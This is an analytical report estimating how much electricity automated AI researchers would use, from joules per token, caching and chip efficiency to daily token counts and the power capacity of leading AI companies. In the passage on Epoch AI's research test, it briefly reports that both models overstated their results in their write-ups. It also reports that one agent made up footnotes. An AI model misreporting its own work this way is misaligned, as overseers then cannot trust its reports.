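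This ratio narrows the range of the desk estimates, which put the RE-Bench run quoted in Milkweed at 0.9 to 50 kilowatt-hours, depending on how much energy its 29 million input tokens take. If 95% of the input is cached, an output token takes 6.5 joules, and a new input token takes a fortieth of that, the run uses about 1 kilowatt-hour. If a new input token instead takes a fifth as much as an output token, which is the ratio of list prices for the open model Kimi K3, the run uses 1.4 kilowatt-hours. The true figure is probably much nearer the bottom of the range than the top, provided the cache works.

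The chip's power also varies with the work. Karfakis and colleagues compared runs on A100 chips whose running times were within 10% of each other and found that their energy use differed by a factor of up to 6.6. Multiplying running time by a fixed power per chip, as the conversions of the desk estimates do, can therefore give a badly wrong energy figure for a single job. The method is safer for a whole data center, because the company must have enough power for peak demand anyway.

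### Many requests, long contexts and partial models

Sharing each reading of the parameters among a group of requests, called a batch, reduces the energy used per token. With 64 requests, it falls from 13 joules to 0.2.

A larger batch also spreads the chip's idle power over more tokens. Vellaisamy and colleagues estimated that idle power accounted for 61% of the energy in their lightest workload and 28% in a heavy one. Small batches waste arithmetic too, because the chip multiplies numbers in fixed-size blocks and fills the empty places with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that an A100 could perform up to 64 times as many multiplications as the job required, and that this waste accounted for up to a fifth of the energy used, excluding idle power.

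Batching saves less energy per token as the context grows, because requests cannot share their stored records. For a 1-billion-parameter model writing 512 tokens, Vellaisamy and colleagues found that going from one request to 16 cut the energy per token by a factor of 11 with 512-token prompts, but only by a factor of 3.7 with 4,096-token prompts. The additional savings also shrink as batches get larger. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *TokenPowerBench* that increasing the batch from 32 to 256 saved about 25% for a 70-billion-parameter model, and that still larger batches saved little more.

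Long contexts raise energy per token even at a fixed batch size. In the same tests, lengthening the prompt from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens roughly tripled the 70-billion-parameter model's energy per token. Long answers have a similar effect, because the record grows with every token the model writes. The 8-billion-parameter model that Vellaisamy and colleagues tested used 0.55 joules per token for answers of 128 tokens and 2.4 joules for answers of 8,192. A model that reasons at length before it acts would therefore use more energy per token.

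Energy per token can fall while total energy rises. When Vellaisamy and colleagues had a small model write 512 tokens per request instead of 10, the energy per token fell from 7.5 to 0.7 joules, but the total energy rose fivefold. The relevant figure for an automated researcher's electricity use is the total energy for a finished piece of work.

Many recent models use a design called a mixture of experts, which divides most of the parameters into groups, called experts, and uses only a few groups for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token. This greatly reduces the arithmetic, but the chips must still hold all the parameters. Different requests also use different experts, so the batch must be larger before several requests share each fetch of an expert's parameters from memory.

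Mixture-of-experts models can waste a lot of energy at low load. One such model, which has 7 billion parameters but activates about 1 billion per token, used 22 joules per token when serving a single short request, compared with 2.4 joules for an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model. When it served 16 requests at once, it used 1.8 joules per token. Niu and colleagues, who used larger batches, found that mixture-of-experts models needed between a third and half as much energy as ordinary models of similar accuracy. A company running thousands of automated researchers could easily fill large batches, so the Niu result is the better guide to its energy use.

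### Why the published figures differ

Niu and colleagues tested more than 15 open models on a cluster of H100s and recorded the power used by the processors and memory as well as by the AI chips. Energy per token rose by a factor of 7.3 between the 1-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, Meta's open model. This is much less than the 70-fold increase in the model's size, although Niu and colleagues describe energy as growing faster than size.

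If that pattern held, a model 100 times as large would need about 9 times the energy per token, whereas *Counting AGIs* assumed 100 times. In other measurements, energy use rose faster than model size. Vartziotis and colleagues cite results from Caravaca and colleagues in which a 70-billion-parameter model used 19 times as much energy per request as one with 8 billion, although it was less than 9 times as large. Large models need several chips, and how well those chips work together can affect energy use more than the parameter count does.

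Vartziotis and colleagues give the lowest figure for a 70-billion-parameter model, 0.22 joules per output token. They calculated it by multiplying 70 billion parameters by six operations per parameter and 0.52 picojoules per operation, which leaves out memory and idle power. Six operations per parameter is the usual count for training, while running a model takes about two, the number that *Position* uses. Using two lowers the result to 0.07 joules.

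The fuller model by Vartziotis and colleagues includes memory and is much more accurate. It predicts 0.171 watt-hours for a request with 500 input and 500 output tokens, close to the 0.179 that Caravaca and colleagues measured. That is about 0.6 joules per token across all 1,000 tokens, or 1.2 to 1.3 joules per output token if the input tokens aren't counted. Vartziotis and colleagues adjusted their model to fit measurements from the same study, so the close match is weaker evidence of accuracy than an independent test would be. For the other three models they compared, the error was between 23% and 27%.

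*Position* reports a higher range of 3 to 4 joules per token for models of about 65 billion parameters. Its main entry, 3.5 joules, is for an H100 system serving eight requests with two-byte parameters. This is plausible because fetching the parameters alone takes 1.5 joules per token at that batch size. The figure falls to 1.2 joules with half-byte parameters, and to 1.1 with compression of the stored context and a batch of 24. These numbers come from separate studies with different software and workloads, so the differences between them only roughly indicate how much energy each technique saves.

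| Source | Model and conditions | What it counts | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vartziotis and colleagues, short formula | 70 billion parameters | Arithmetic only | 0.22 |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, full model | 70 billion, 500 tokens in and 500 out | AI chip | 0.6 per token processed, 1.2 per output token |
| *Position* | About 65 billion, batch of 8 | Varies by study | 3 to 4 |
| Vellaisamy and colleagues | 8 billion, one request | AI chip | 4.9 to 6.0 |
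| Vellaisamy and colleagues | 8 billion, batch of 16, 128 to 8,192 tokens out | AI chip | 0.55 to 2.4 |

The 16-fold gap between 0.22 and 3.5 joules thus arises mostly because the lower figure ignores memory, while the higher one spreads the energy of fetching the parameters over only eight requests. An 8-billion-parameter model serving one request uses more energy per token than either figure, even though those figures are for models eight or nine times its size. Dividing the energy by all tokens instead of output tokens alone halves the result when input and output are equal, and would reduce it by a factor of a hundred or more for an agent that reads far more than it writes.

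Software makes a smaller difference. Niu and colleagues found that programs built for serving models used 25 to 40% less energy per token than a standard research library. Storing the parameters of a 405-billion-parameter model in one byte instead of two saved about 30%. Even then, the model produced only 63 tokens a second in the largest test, while commercial systems can produce thousands on a single chip. Measurements from a lightly loaded university cluster are therefore a poor guide to how much energy a large AI company would use per token.

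### The energy cost of speed

Real chips show the same trade-off between speed and total output that AI 2027 calculated for a hypothetical chip. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) report that in one configuration of InferenceX, the research firm's public test of AI chips, each chip produces about 5,900 tokens a second when every user receives 25 tokens a second. At 260 tokens a second per user, each chip produces about 200, so running each copy about ten times as fast cuts the chip's total output by a factor of about 30.

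The table below converts this into electricity, assuming 2.17 kilowatts per chip. That is SemiAnalysis' figure for a B200, one of the H200's successors, and it includes cooling and other overhead. A million tokens per workday is an invented round number.

| | 25 tokens a second | 260 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Copies per chip | 236 | 0.8 |
| Joules per token | 0.37 | 11 |
| Energy per workday of a million tokens | 0.1 kWh | 3 kWh |
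| Power for a million such workdays per day | 4 MW | 126 MW |
| Power for a million copies running nonstop | 9 MW | 2.8 GW |

A million fast copies draw about 300 times as much power as a million slow ones and do ten times the work, so they use about 30 times as much energy for the same work. The actual ratio may be smaller because chips draw somewhat less power when they have less to do, but the company still has to provide the power capacity for those chips. Agents with long contexts would produce fewer tokens per chip at either speed.

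The measured penalty for speed is much larger than the forecasts of automated research assume. Under Steinhardt's rule, which Aschenbrenner used, running copies ten times as fast reduces the hardware's total output by about two-thirds. In the InferenceX configuration, the reduction is 97%. AI 2027's imagined chip could run copies 30 times as fast for 15 times the energy per token, while the measured system needs 30 times the energy per token to run them ten times as fast.

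The comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecasts, because 260 tokens a second is close to that system's limit, where the energy penalty for speed is greatest. Newer hardware has a higher limit. The cloud company CoreWeave tested Vera Rubin, the successor to the B200's generation, on DeepSeek R1, an older open model. The system produced 96,446 output tokens a second per megawatt at 300 tokens a second per user, and 70,703 at 350. These figures convert to 10 and 14 joules per output token, so a 17% increase in speed required 36% more energy per token.

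Specialized software can make existing chips generate tokens faster. TileRT, a program that keeps a whole model running continuously on the chip to avoid delays between steps, reached 340 tokens a second on eight B200s, compared with 181 for the fastest earlier result in the same test. But TileRT can serve only one request at a time, so at 2.17 kilowatts per chip, a single copy of the model would use 17 kilowatts, as much as 14 American households.

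A company might still accept such costs for work that one researcher must do in sequence, such as finding a fault that is delaying everyone else. For work that can be divided among many copies, slow copies are far cheaper. Running researchers faster also increases the number of chips needed in the same proportion as the power capacity, so it does not by itself make electricity scarcer than chips.

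### Coding agents and newer chips

Until recently, most speed tests used prompts and responses of fixed length, typically 8,000 and 1,000 tokens. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, describe a test that SemiAnalysis built from 393 of its own recorded sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. AgentX sends the same sequence of requests to each system, with the original pauses, and raises the number of simultaneous sessions to measure how much work the system can handle at each speed.

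These sessions put a heavy load on memory. In the runs on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, and a well-run system can take over 95% of the input from its cache. At the H100's energy per operation, the arithmetic to process all 88,000 tokens without the cache takes about 4.5 kilojoules. With 95% of them cached, it takes about 0.2 kilojoules.

That saving depends on the hardware as well as on the agent, because the chip needs room for the stored records. The B300, which has 50% more memory than the B200, already had 91% of the input in its fast memory while serving 384 sessions. The B200 had 73% while serving 196, and had to fetch most of the rest from slower memory. With the larger Kimi K3 model, the B300's share fell below 10% once it served more than eight sessions, although 95% was possible in theory.

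This is one reason the H200 does badly. The GB300 system links 72 chips of the B300's generation in one rack. NVIDIA, which makes all these chips, reports that on AgentX the system achieves up to 15 times the H200's output per megawatt with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times with Kimi K3. Quilici and colleagues note that engineers have put little effort into tuning the H200's generation of chips for Kimi K3, which explains part of the larger ratio.

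NVIDIA reports that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt, at 160 tokens a second per user on DeepSeek V4 Pro. NVIDIA measured this itself using the AgentX sessions, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result. CoreWeave's tests with fixed prompts and DeepSeek R1 suggest a much smaller lead. SemiAnalysis compared CoreWeave's numbers, which it did not verify, with its own GB300 results from July 2026. It found that Vera Rubin's output per megawatt was about 2 times the GB300's at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, and about 4 times at 200.

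| Comparison | Test | Gain in output per unit of energy or power | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 over H100 | Ordinary models of 1 to 8 billion parameters | 1.2 to 1.6 | Vellaisamy and colleagues |
| GB300 over H200 | AgentX, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Up to 15 | AgentX results that NVIDIA reports |
| GB300 over H200 | AgentX, Kimi K3 | Up to 80 | AgentX results that NVIDIA reports |
| Vera Rubin over GB300 | Fixed prompts, DeepSeek R1 | 2 to 5.4, depending on speed | CoreWeave for Vera Rubin, SemiAnalysis for GB300 |
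| Vera Rubin over GB300 | AgentX, DeepSeek V4 Pro, 160 tokens a second | Up to 30 | NVIDIA |

The largest ratios usually appear where the older system is close to its maximum speed and can serve only a few users. In CoreWeave's tests, the ratio between Vera Rubin and the GB300 peaks at 5.4, at 300 tokens a second per user. SemiAnalysis says this is because the GB300 can barely run at that speed. The GB300 cannot run the test at 350 tokens a second, so no ratio can be calculated there.

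The average efficiency gain from new chips depends on how much work a company does at each speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it produces 90% of its tokens slowly, at 1 joule each on the old chips, and 10% fast, at 10 joules each. New chips that are twice as efficient for the slow tokens and 30 times as efficient for the fast ones would cut the average from 1.9 joules per token to 0.48, about a fourfold gain. A company that ran everything slowly would see only a twofold gain.

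Differences in software can also distort the ratios. CoreWeave advertised a tenfold lead for Vera Rubin over the GB200, the GB300's predecessor, but its GB200 results dated from 2025 and did not include a year of later software improvements. On the B200, better software alone raised output per megawatt by a factor of about 1.7 in the six weeks after DeepSeek V4 Pro came out.

In those B200 results, throughput at 50 tokens a second per user rose from 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt to nearly 500,000. Energy use therefore fell from 3.3 joules per token to 2.0, including cooling and other overhead. SemiAnalysis often counts input tokens in its totals. If it does so here, with eight input tokens for every output token, 2.0 joules per token is equivalent to 18 joules per output token. At the high end of the speed range, CoreWeave's result and the ratio of 5.4 imply about 56 joules per output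 token for the GB300.

NVIDIA reports that in AgentPerf, a similar test from the research firm Artificial Analysis, one megawatt could run 61,400 simultaneous coding agents on the GB300 and 2,600 on the H200. The agents used DeepSeek V4 Pro at about 30 tokens a second. That is 16 watts per agent on the GB300, less than a human brain uses, and 385 watts on the H200.

AgentPerf uses the power the systems draw during the test, which leaves out some of what a data center must supply. The GB300 serves 57.5 agents per chip, so if each chip needs at least the B200's 2.17 kilowatts, an agent needs at least about 38 watts. At 38 watts each, a million agents would draw 38 megawatts, and each would use 0.3 kilowatt-hours in eight hours. That is slightly below the range of the better desk estimates, 0.5 to 20 kilowatt-hours per workday, but an agent writing 30 tokens a second may take longer than eight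 hours to do a person's day of work.

### Closed models, idle chips and tools

All these tests use open models, because outsiders cannot install the leading companies' models on their own chips. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, as a stand-in for those models and place it in the same size range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5. The choice of model matters because it changed the GB300's lead over the H200 from 15 to 80. A leading company may also have better software than the public programs used in the tests, which would lower its energy per token.

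The benchmarks send the chips a steady stream of requests. A real service has quiet hours and spare capacity, and *Position* lists utilization of 30 to 70%. At those rates, a company needs 1.4 to 3.3 times as much power capacity as it would at full utilization to produce the same output. Automated researchers could keep utilization higher, because they can work through the night and wait in a queue when customers are busy.

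The agent tests also exclude the ordinary processors that run an agent's tools. AgentX reproduces the pauses when the original agent was compiling a program or searching files, and AgentPerf inserts simulated pauses with a median of one second, but neither test runs the tools. An automated researcher may spend hours running software tests on such processors. The AI chips draw 38 watts per agent, so even one or two busy processor cores could add noticeably to the total.

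## Records of agents at work: how many tokens a day of research takes

An AI worker's daily electricity use is the joules per token multiplied by the number of tokens it uses in a day. Agents leave detailed logs, so the number of tokens can now be estimated without guessing at the speed of human thought. However, most public logs come from programmers, and hardly any record an agent doing original research.

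### Tokens in a working day

In 2025, GPT-5 used 0.8 to 8 million tokens on METR's tasks for each workday the tasks would take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model is expected to complete half the time, and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people. An agent can therefore use a workday's tokens in a few hours.

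Newer models take on longer tasks and seem to use more tokens per human hour. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, appears to have needed an allowance of tens of millions of tokens to reach a time horizon of a few hours. This is only weak evidence, because the model may not have used its full allowance. Tokens per human hour should still rise with task length, because the model processes the agent's whole record again at every step. If the record grows steadily, twice as many steps take about four times as many tokens.

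The most useful figures for paid work are the SemiAnalysis examples behind the Forum post's correction, in which eight hours of an analyst's work took $7 to $30 worth of tokens. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) estimates the firm's average price at $0.99 per million tokens, so a workday takes about 7 to 30 million tokens. SemiAnalysis chose these examples to show how well agents pay off, so they may well leave out jobs that went badly.

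The firm's total use suggests that a human-equivalent workday takes many more tokens. Nishball and colleagues report just under 5 billion tokens a month per employee, or about 240 million per working day. Many of these probably go to failed attempts, exploration and work that nobody would have paid a person to do, since at 7 to 30 million tokens per human-equivalent workday, agents would add the output of an implausible 8 to 34 people per employee. If the agents only doubled each employee's output, a human-equivalent workday would take 240 million tokens.

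Ordinary programmers use far fewer tokens. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's documentation for the figure that the average developer spends $150 to $250 a month on Claude Code. At SemiAnalysis's price per token, that is 7 to 12 million tokens per working day. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, or four hours per working day. If both averages describe the same people, eight hours of use takes roughly 14 to 23 million tokens.

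Individual logs give similar or higher figures. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) found that a median Claude Code session made 24 requests and used 592,000 tokens. Couch often runs two or three agents at once and spends $15 to $20 on a typical day, which would buy about 15 to 20 million tokens. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, Zeke Hausfather counted 3.2 billion tokens over eight weeks in 2026, or 57 million a day. Hausfather's 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model. Another user's log, *AI and Energy*, comes to nearly 2 billion tokens in a month.

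Company totals are a poor guide to tokens per workday. Meta's employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days while an internal leaderboard ranked the heaviest users. According to Huang and colleagues, some employees had agents do research for hours just to use up tokens.

### What the tokens consist of

An agent can use 10 million tokens while writing very little. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology* gives a median request of 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens for the recorded sessions in AgentX. Seventy such requests use about 10 million tokens, of which the agent writes about 31,000, or roughly 23,000 words. In the larger collection from which SemiAnalysis chose the AgentX sessions, the average session used 74 million tokens, and 99% of the input came from the cache.

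The share of input tokens that an agent reuses from the cache in practice depends on the serving system. SemiAnalysis gives a theoretical median of 99.2% for AgentX, while Quilici and colleagues describe a well-tuned system that achieved 92.4%. The share also changes during a session. In an illustrative session in SemiAnalysis' *AgentX benchmark datasets*, the twentieth request takes 234,900 of its 236,500 input tokens (99.3%) from the cache, but the share for the whole session is 92.6% because the early requests had less to reuse. If a cached token takes a tenth of the energy of a new one, a drop from 99% to 93% raises the energy for input by about half.

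Less of the input comes from the cache when the user takes longer to reply. Vaughan (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, summarizes a study of 13.5 million coding sessions. The cache supplied over 95% of the input when the user replied within two minutes, about 70% after a pause of two to ten minutes, and 5% or less after a longer pause. The median pause was 25 minutes.

An automated researcher would have to wait for experiments, some of which run for hours. If it returned to an empty cache 20 times a day with a record of 142,000 tokens, it would have to reprocess 2.8 million tokens. The company could avoid this by moving idle records to cheaper memory. In one test that Quilici and colleagues report, reloading a 32,000-token record from ordinary memory took 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took about 2.5 seconds.

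Tokens are easy to overcount. Claude Code can log the usage total for one response on several lines, and The Climate Brink found that adding up every line overstated the overall total by a factor of about 2.2. Claude, which helped with that analysis, also read two copies of each file for its first estimate, which doubled the result.

### Ten million tokens in kilowatt-hours

In Hausfather's log, 96% of the tokens were cached input and 0.4% were output. At those proportions, 10 million tokens would consist of 9.6 million cached input tokens, 360,000 new input tokens and 40,000 output tokens.

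The energy per token comes from the tests of the B200 running DeepSeek V4 Pro. Eight new input tokens and one output token together took about 18 joules, including cooling and other overhead, if SemiAnalysis's totals count input. The tests don't show how much of that energy went to input and how much to output. Anthropic charges five times as much for an output token as for a new input token, while in measurements on a small model an output token took about 40 times as much energy, so the table uses each ratio in turn. It assumes that a cached token takes a tenth of the energy of a new input token, the same ratio as in Anthropic's prices.

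| Kind of token | Number | Joules per token, 5:1 | Energy, 5:1 | Joules per token, 40:1 | Energy, 40:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 9,600,000 | 0.14 | 0.37 kWh | 0.04 | 0.10 kWh |
| New input | 360,000 | 1.4 | 0.14 kWh | 0.4 | 0.04 kWh |
| Output | 40,000 | 6.9 | 0.08 kWh | 15 | 0.17 kWh |
| Total | 10,000,000 | | 0.6 kWh | | 0.3 kWh |

At 0.3 to 0.6 kilowatt-hours per workday, a million workers would draw 13 to 25 megawatts, about as much as a million human brains.

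The least certain input is the energy used per cached token. The Climate Brink uses bounds of 1% and 25% of a new token's energy. At 25%, the 5:1 total would rise to 1.1 kilowatt-hours, and with no caching it would be 3.9 kilowatt-hours. If the researcher returned to an empty cache 20 times a day, that would add about 1.1 kilowatt-hours, more than the rest of the day's work takes.

Each output token also takes more energy when an agent's record is long than it did in the DeepSeek tests, which used short prompts. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* estimates that long reasoning and agentic queries use over ten times as much energy as ordinary ones, partly because the chips can serve fewer of them at once. But output is such a small share of the tokens that even at 56 joules per output token, the figure for a GB300 near its top speed, the 5:1 total would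 rise only to about 1.1 kilowatt-hours.

Tests of whole systems give lower estimates, and they don't require dividing energy among kinds of token. The system with the 92.4% cache rate processed 53,004 tokens a second per chip. If each chip draws 2.17 kilowatts, as the B200 does, processing 10 million tokens takes 0.11 kilowatt-hours. The system's model is designed to keep its stored record small, so larger models would need more.

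AgentPerf gives a similar result after conversion. NVIDIA reports that the benchmark's requests average about 27,000 tokens. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* explains that the results per megawatt count only the power of the AI chip and its memory, so this estimate uses the fuller figure of 38 watts per agent for the GB300. If an agent writes 400 tokens per request at 30 tokens a second, and each request takes 20 seconds including waiting, the agent processes about 39 million tokens in eight hours. At 38 watts, that is 0.08 kilowatt-hours per 10 million tokens.

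The personal logs work out to about 0.5 to 0.7 kilowatt-hours per 10 million tokens, but they are not independent measurements. Couch started from Epoch AI's estimate that a question with 100,000 tokens of input takes 40 watt-hours on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and used Anthropic's prices to divide that energy between input and output. This gives 1.4 joules for a new input token and 7.0 for an output token, almost exactly matching the 5:1 column. The match is partly luck, since the models and chips were different. The Climate Brink used three published methods, including Couch's, and estimated 170 kilowatt-hours for the eight weeks, with a range of 70 to 330.

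Prices can be a misleading guide to energy use. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Google scheduled the prices of two Gemini 4 models to double on December 1, 2026, which presumably did not change how much electricity they use. Google charges 5% as much for cached input as for new input on those models, compared with 10% at Anthropic.

### Why the price-based estimate is so much higher

The price-based desk estimate was 20 kilowatt-hours for 12 million tokens, or 17 kilowatt-hours for 10 million. That is roughly 30 to 60 times the bottom-up result. Poor caching cannot explain the gap, because even a day with no caching comes to less than a quarter of the 17 kilowatt-hours.

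Much of the gap comes from the share of the price that covers the cost of delivery. The desk estimate assumed a price of $1.40 per million tokens, with 60% of it covering delivery. Using SemiAnalysis's price of $0.99 lowers the result to 12 kilowatt-hours. Nishball and colleagues report that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% to over 70% in 2026, which leaves less than 30% for delivery and lowers the result further, to 6 kilowatt-hours.

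The hardware is also expensive compared with the electricity it uses. Nishball and colleagues put the capital cost of a GB300 system at $37.40 per watt, or about $7.50 per watt per year over five years. Supplying one watt all year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour costs 53 cents. Electricity is then under 7% of the combined cost, rather than the 12% in the desk estimate, which lowers the result to about 3 kilowatt-hours.

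Ordinary causes could explain the remaining factor of five to ten. Idle time alone can raise the power capacity needed by a factor of 1.4 to 3.3. Anthropic's models may need more energy per token than DeepSeek V4 Pro, and some of them probably run on older chips. A cautious planning figure would be 1 to 3 kilowatt-hours per 10 million tokens, while 0.3 to 0.6 kilowatt-hours would be a fair estimate for busy modern chips.

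Anthropic's revenue and data center capacity provide a rough check on two estimates of electricity use per dollar. Couch's usage works out to about 75 watt-hours per dollar. At that rate, revenue of $10 billion a year corresponds to 85 megawatts for inference. At the desk estimate's 1.2 kilowatt-hours per dollar, the same revenue would require 1.4 gigawatts. Couch put the company's entire data center capacity at the time, including training, at over one gigawatt. The 85 megawatts could still be too low, because subscribers may get more tokens per dollar than customers who pay by the token.

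### How much research the agents do

A day of coding counts as a day of research only if agents can also do the rest of the job. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work that Claude led. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and bias in those ratings could change the 26% substantially, though probably not enough to account for the whole rise. The figure also combines research with development, and development tasks such as fixing a training program are much closer to the work in the coding logs than research tasks such as deciding what to study.

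Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to develop a training method as good as a recent human-devised one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and their results are weaker evidence about invention because they had already been exposed to the method.

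The money in that test went to experiments, which a count of the agents' tokens doesn't include. At an illustrative price of $3 per H100-hour, $3,000 would buy 1,000 hours, which would use about 1,100 kilowatt-hours of electricity. An agent could process billions of tokens with that much electricity.

METR's "expenditure horizon" is the spending level at which an AI agent becomes more expensive than people for the same progress. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that the best models reached the low thousands of dollars on NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train faster. METR values the human effort on that problem at about $250,000. It tested nothing newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the horizon may well be higher now. Still, the result suggests that agents can cheaply handle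 a small part of a research problem long before they can handle all of it.

Agents have also struggled with less technical work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher gave agents three real tasks in February. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive economic model, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after giving about 40 comments, the researcher still preferred to rewrite it from scratch. ChatGPT Atlas copied an article to a newsletter site but made up the footnotes. Those models are now old, but the results show that tokens can go into work that nobody uses.

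### Electricity per accepted result

If each attempt has the same chance of success and someone checks every one, the electricity for a usable result is:

**energy per accepted result = (energy per attempt + energy to check it) ÷ share of attempts accepted**

Suppose an attempt takes 0.6 kilowatt-hours and checking it takes another 0.3. If half the attempts succeed, as at METR's time horizon, each accepted result takes 1.8 kilowatt-hours. If one in ten succeeds, it takes 9, and if one in a hundred succeeds, it takes 90. At these three success rates, producing a million accepted workdays a day would require 75 megawatts, 375 megawatts and 3.75 gigawatts, respectively.

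Human workdays also include time spent on failed attempts, often a lot of it. If a person needs 20 days to produce one accepted result, an agent that makes 20 day-sized attempts for the same result is no less efficient per workday. Only failures beyond the human rate raise the energy of a human-equivalent workday. The formula also doesn't work when attempts fail for the same reason. Seven runs that each achieve 15% of a method's gain don't together achieve the full gain.

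Checking results may be a harder limit than retrying tasks. A programming task often has tests that run in seconds, but a research claim may need a new experiment, and the overstated write-ups in Epoch AI's test show why an agent's own report is not enough. If people do the checking, their time could limit the amount of research long before electricity does.

Teams of agents use even more tokens. In AgentX, 44% of sessions use subagents, helpers that the main agent starts for part of a job. Each subagent begins with a fresh record, so it can reuse little at first. Hausfather's heaviest day, when several agents worked in parallel on a large geospatial analysis, used an estimated 11 kilowatt-hours, compared with a daily average of 3. A team can finish sooner than a single agent, but if five agents try the same problem and the user keeps one answer, the work has used five times the energy.

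A stronger model can reverse some of this. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* argues that cost per task matters more than cost per token, since Claude Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus but solves the same problem with fewer tokens. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) describes a model that cost $5.83 per finished task, while a rival with more expensive tokens cost $2.56.

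The table converts the daily token counts to electricity at 0.03 to 0.06 kilowatt-hours per million tokens, the range for busy modern chips. The last row starts from Tunguz's figure of over $600 a day for the median OpenAI researcher in August 2026, converted to tokens at about $1 per million.

| Record | Million tokens per day | What the day measures | kWh per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, analyst tasks | 7 to 30 | Human-equivalent workday | 0.2 to 1.8 |
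| Average Claude Code developer | 7 to 12 | One user's working day | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Couch | 15 to 20 | One user's working day | 0.5 to 1.2 |
| The Climate Brink | 57 | One user's calendar day | 1.7 to 3.4 |
| SemiAnalysis, all use | 240 | One employee's working day | 7 to 14 |
| OpenAI, median researcher | 600 | One researcher's day | 18 to 36 |

Only the analyst-task data include both token use and the human time replaced. The other rows show how many tokens one person's agents use, but not how much human work they do, which could be a tenth of a workday or ten workdays. The OpenAI row is the closest to AI research but the hardest to interpret. If those agents do the work of 20 people, each workday of work takes 30 million tokens, in line with the analyst tasks. If they only double the researcher's output, each workday of work takes 600 million tokens, and a million automated workers using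 tokens at that rate would draw 0.8 to 1.5 gigawatts.

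## How much power the leading companies have, and how they divide it

At the highest rate of token use on record, a million automated workers would take up 40 to 80% of the power capacity that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The company needed that capacity to train models, run experiments and serve about a billion users.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its power capacity over several years. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave figures of about 0.2 gigawatts for the end of 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and 1.9 for 2025, roughly tripling each year. Computing power grew faster, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips to 1.7 million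 over those two years.

### Estimates for five developers

The other companies have disclosed less, so Epoch AI combined power figures, spending reports and chip counts to estimate what each was using in December 2025. The power figures marked "converted" below assume 950 H100-equivalents per megawatt, close to Epoch AI's ratio for OpenAI's mix of Nvidia chips.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Power | Main evidence |
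|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 1.9 GW | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 1.7 GW (converted) | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 1.4 GW | An OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 1.0 GW (converted) | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
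| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 0.6 GW (converted) | Chip counts at known sites |

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing capacity by dividing each year's added megawatts among the chips Nvidia was selling at about that time, then converting each type to H100-equivalents. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the main estimate. The two methods agree less well for 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

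Epoch AI estimates a 90% chance that OpenAI's gigawatt figures measure the peak draw of its computing equipment alone. With the overhead of a large new data center, 1.9 gigawatts of equipment would need 2.1 to 2.5 gigawatts from the grid.

The 1.4-gigawatt figure for Anthropic is less reliable because it comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. The memo puts Anthropic's power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. This may be because much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year and because the Amazon and Google chips it rents are cheaper than Nvidia's. Amazon's sites in Indiana and Mississippi alone probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above a million is plausible.

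The estimates for DeepMind and Meta depend on how Google and Meta divide their chips. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that 69% of them were running and that 46% of the running chips served DeepMind, though the latter share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Meta also uses its chips to select advertisements and posts, and Epoch AI assigns about half of the chips to Meta's AI laboratory.

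### Growth in 2026

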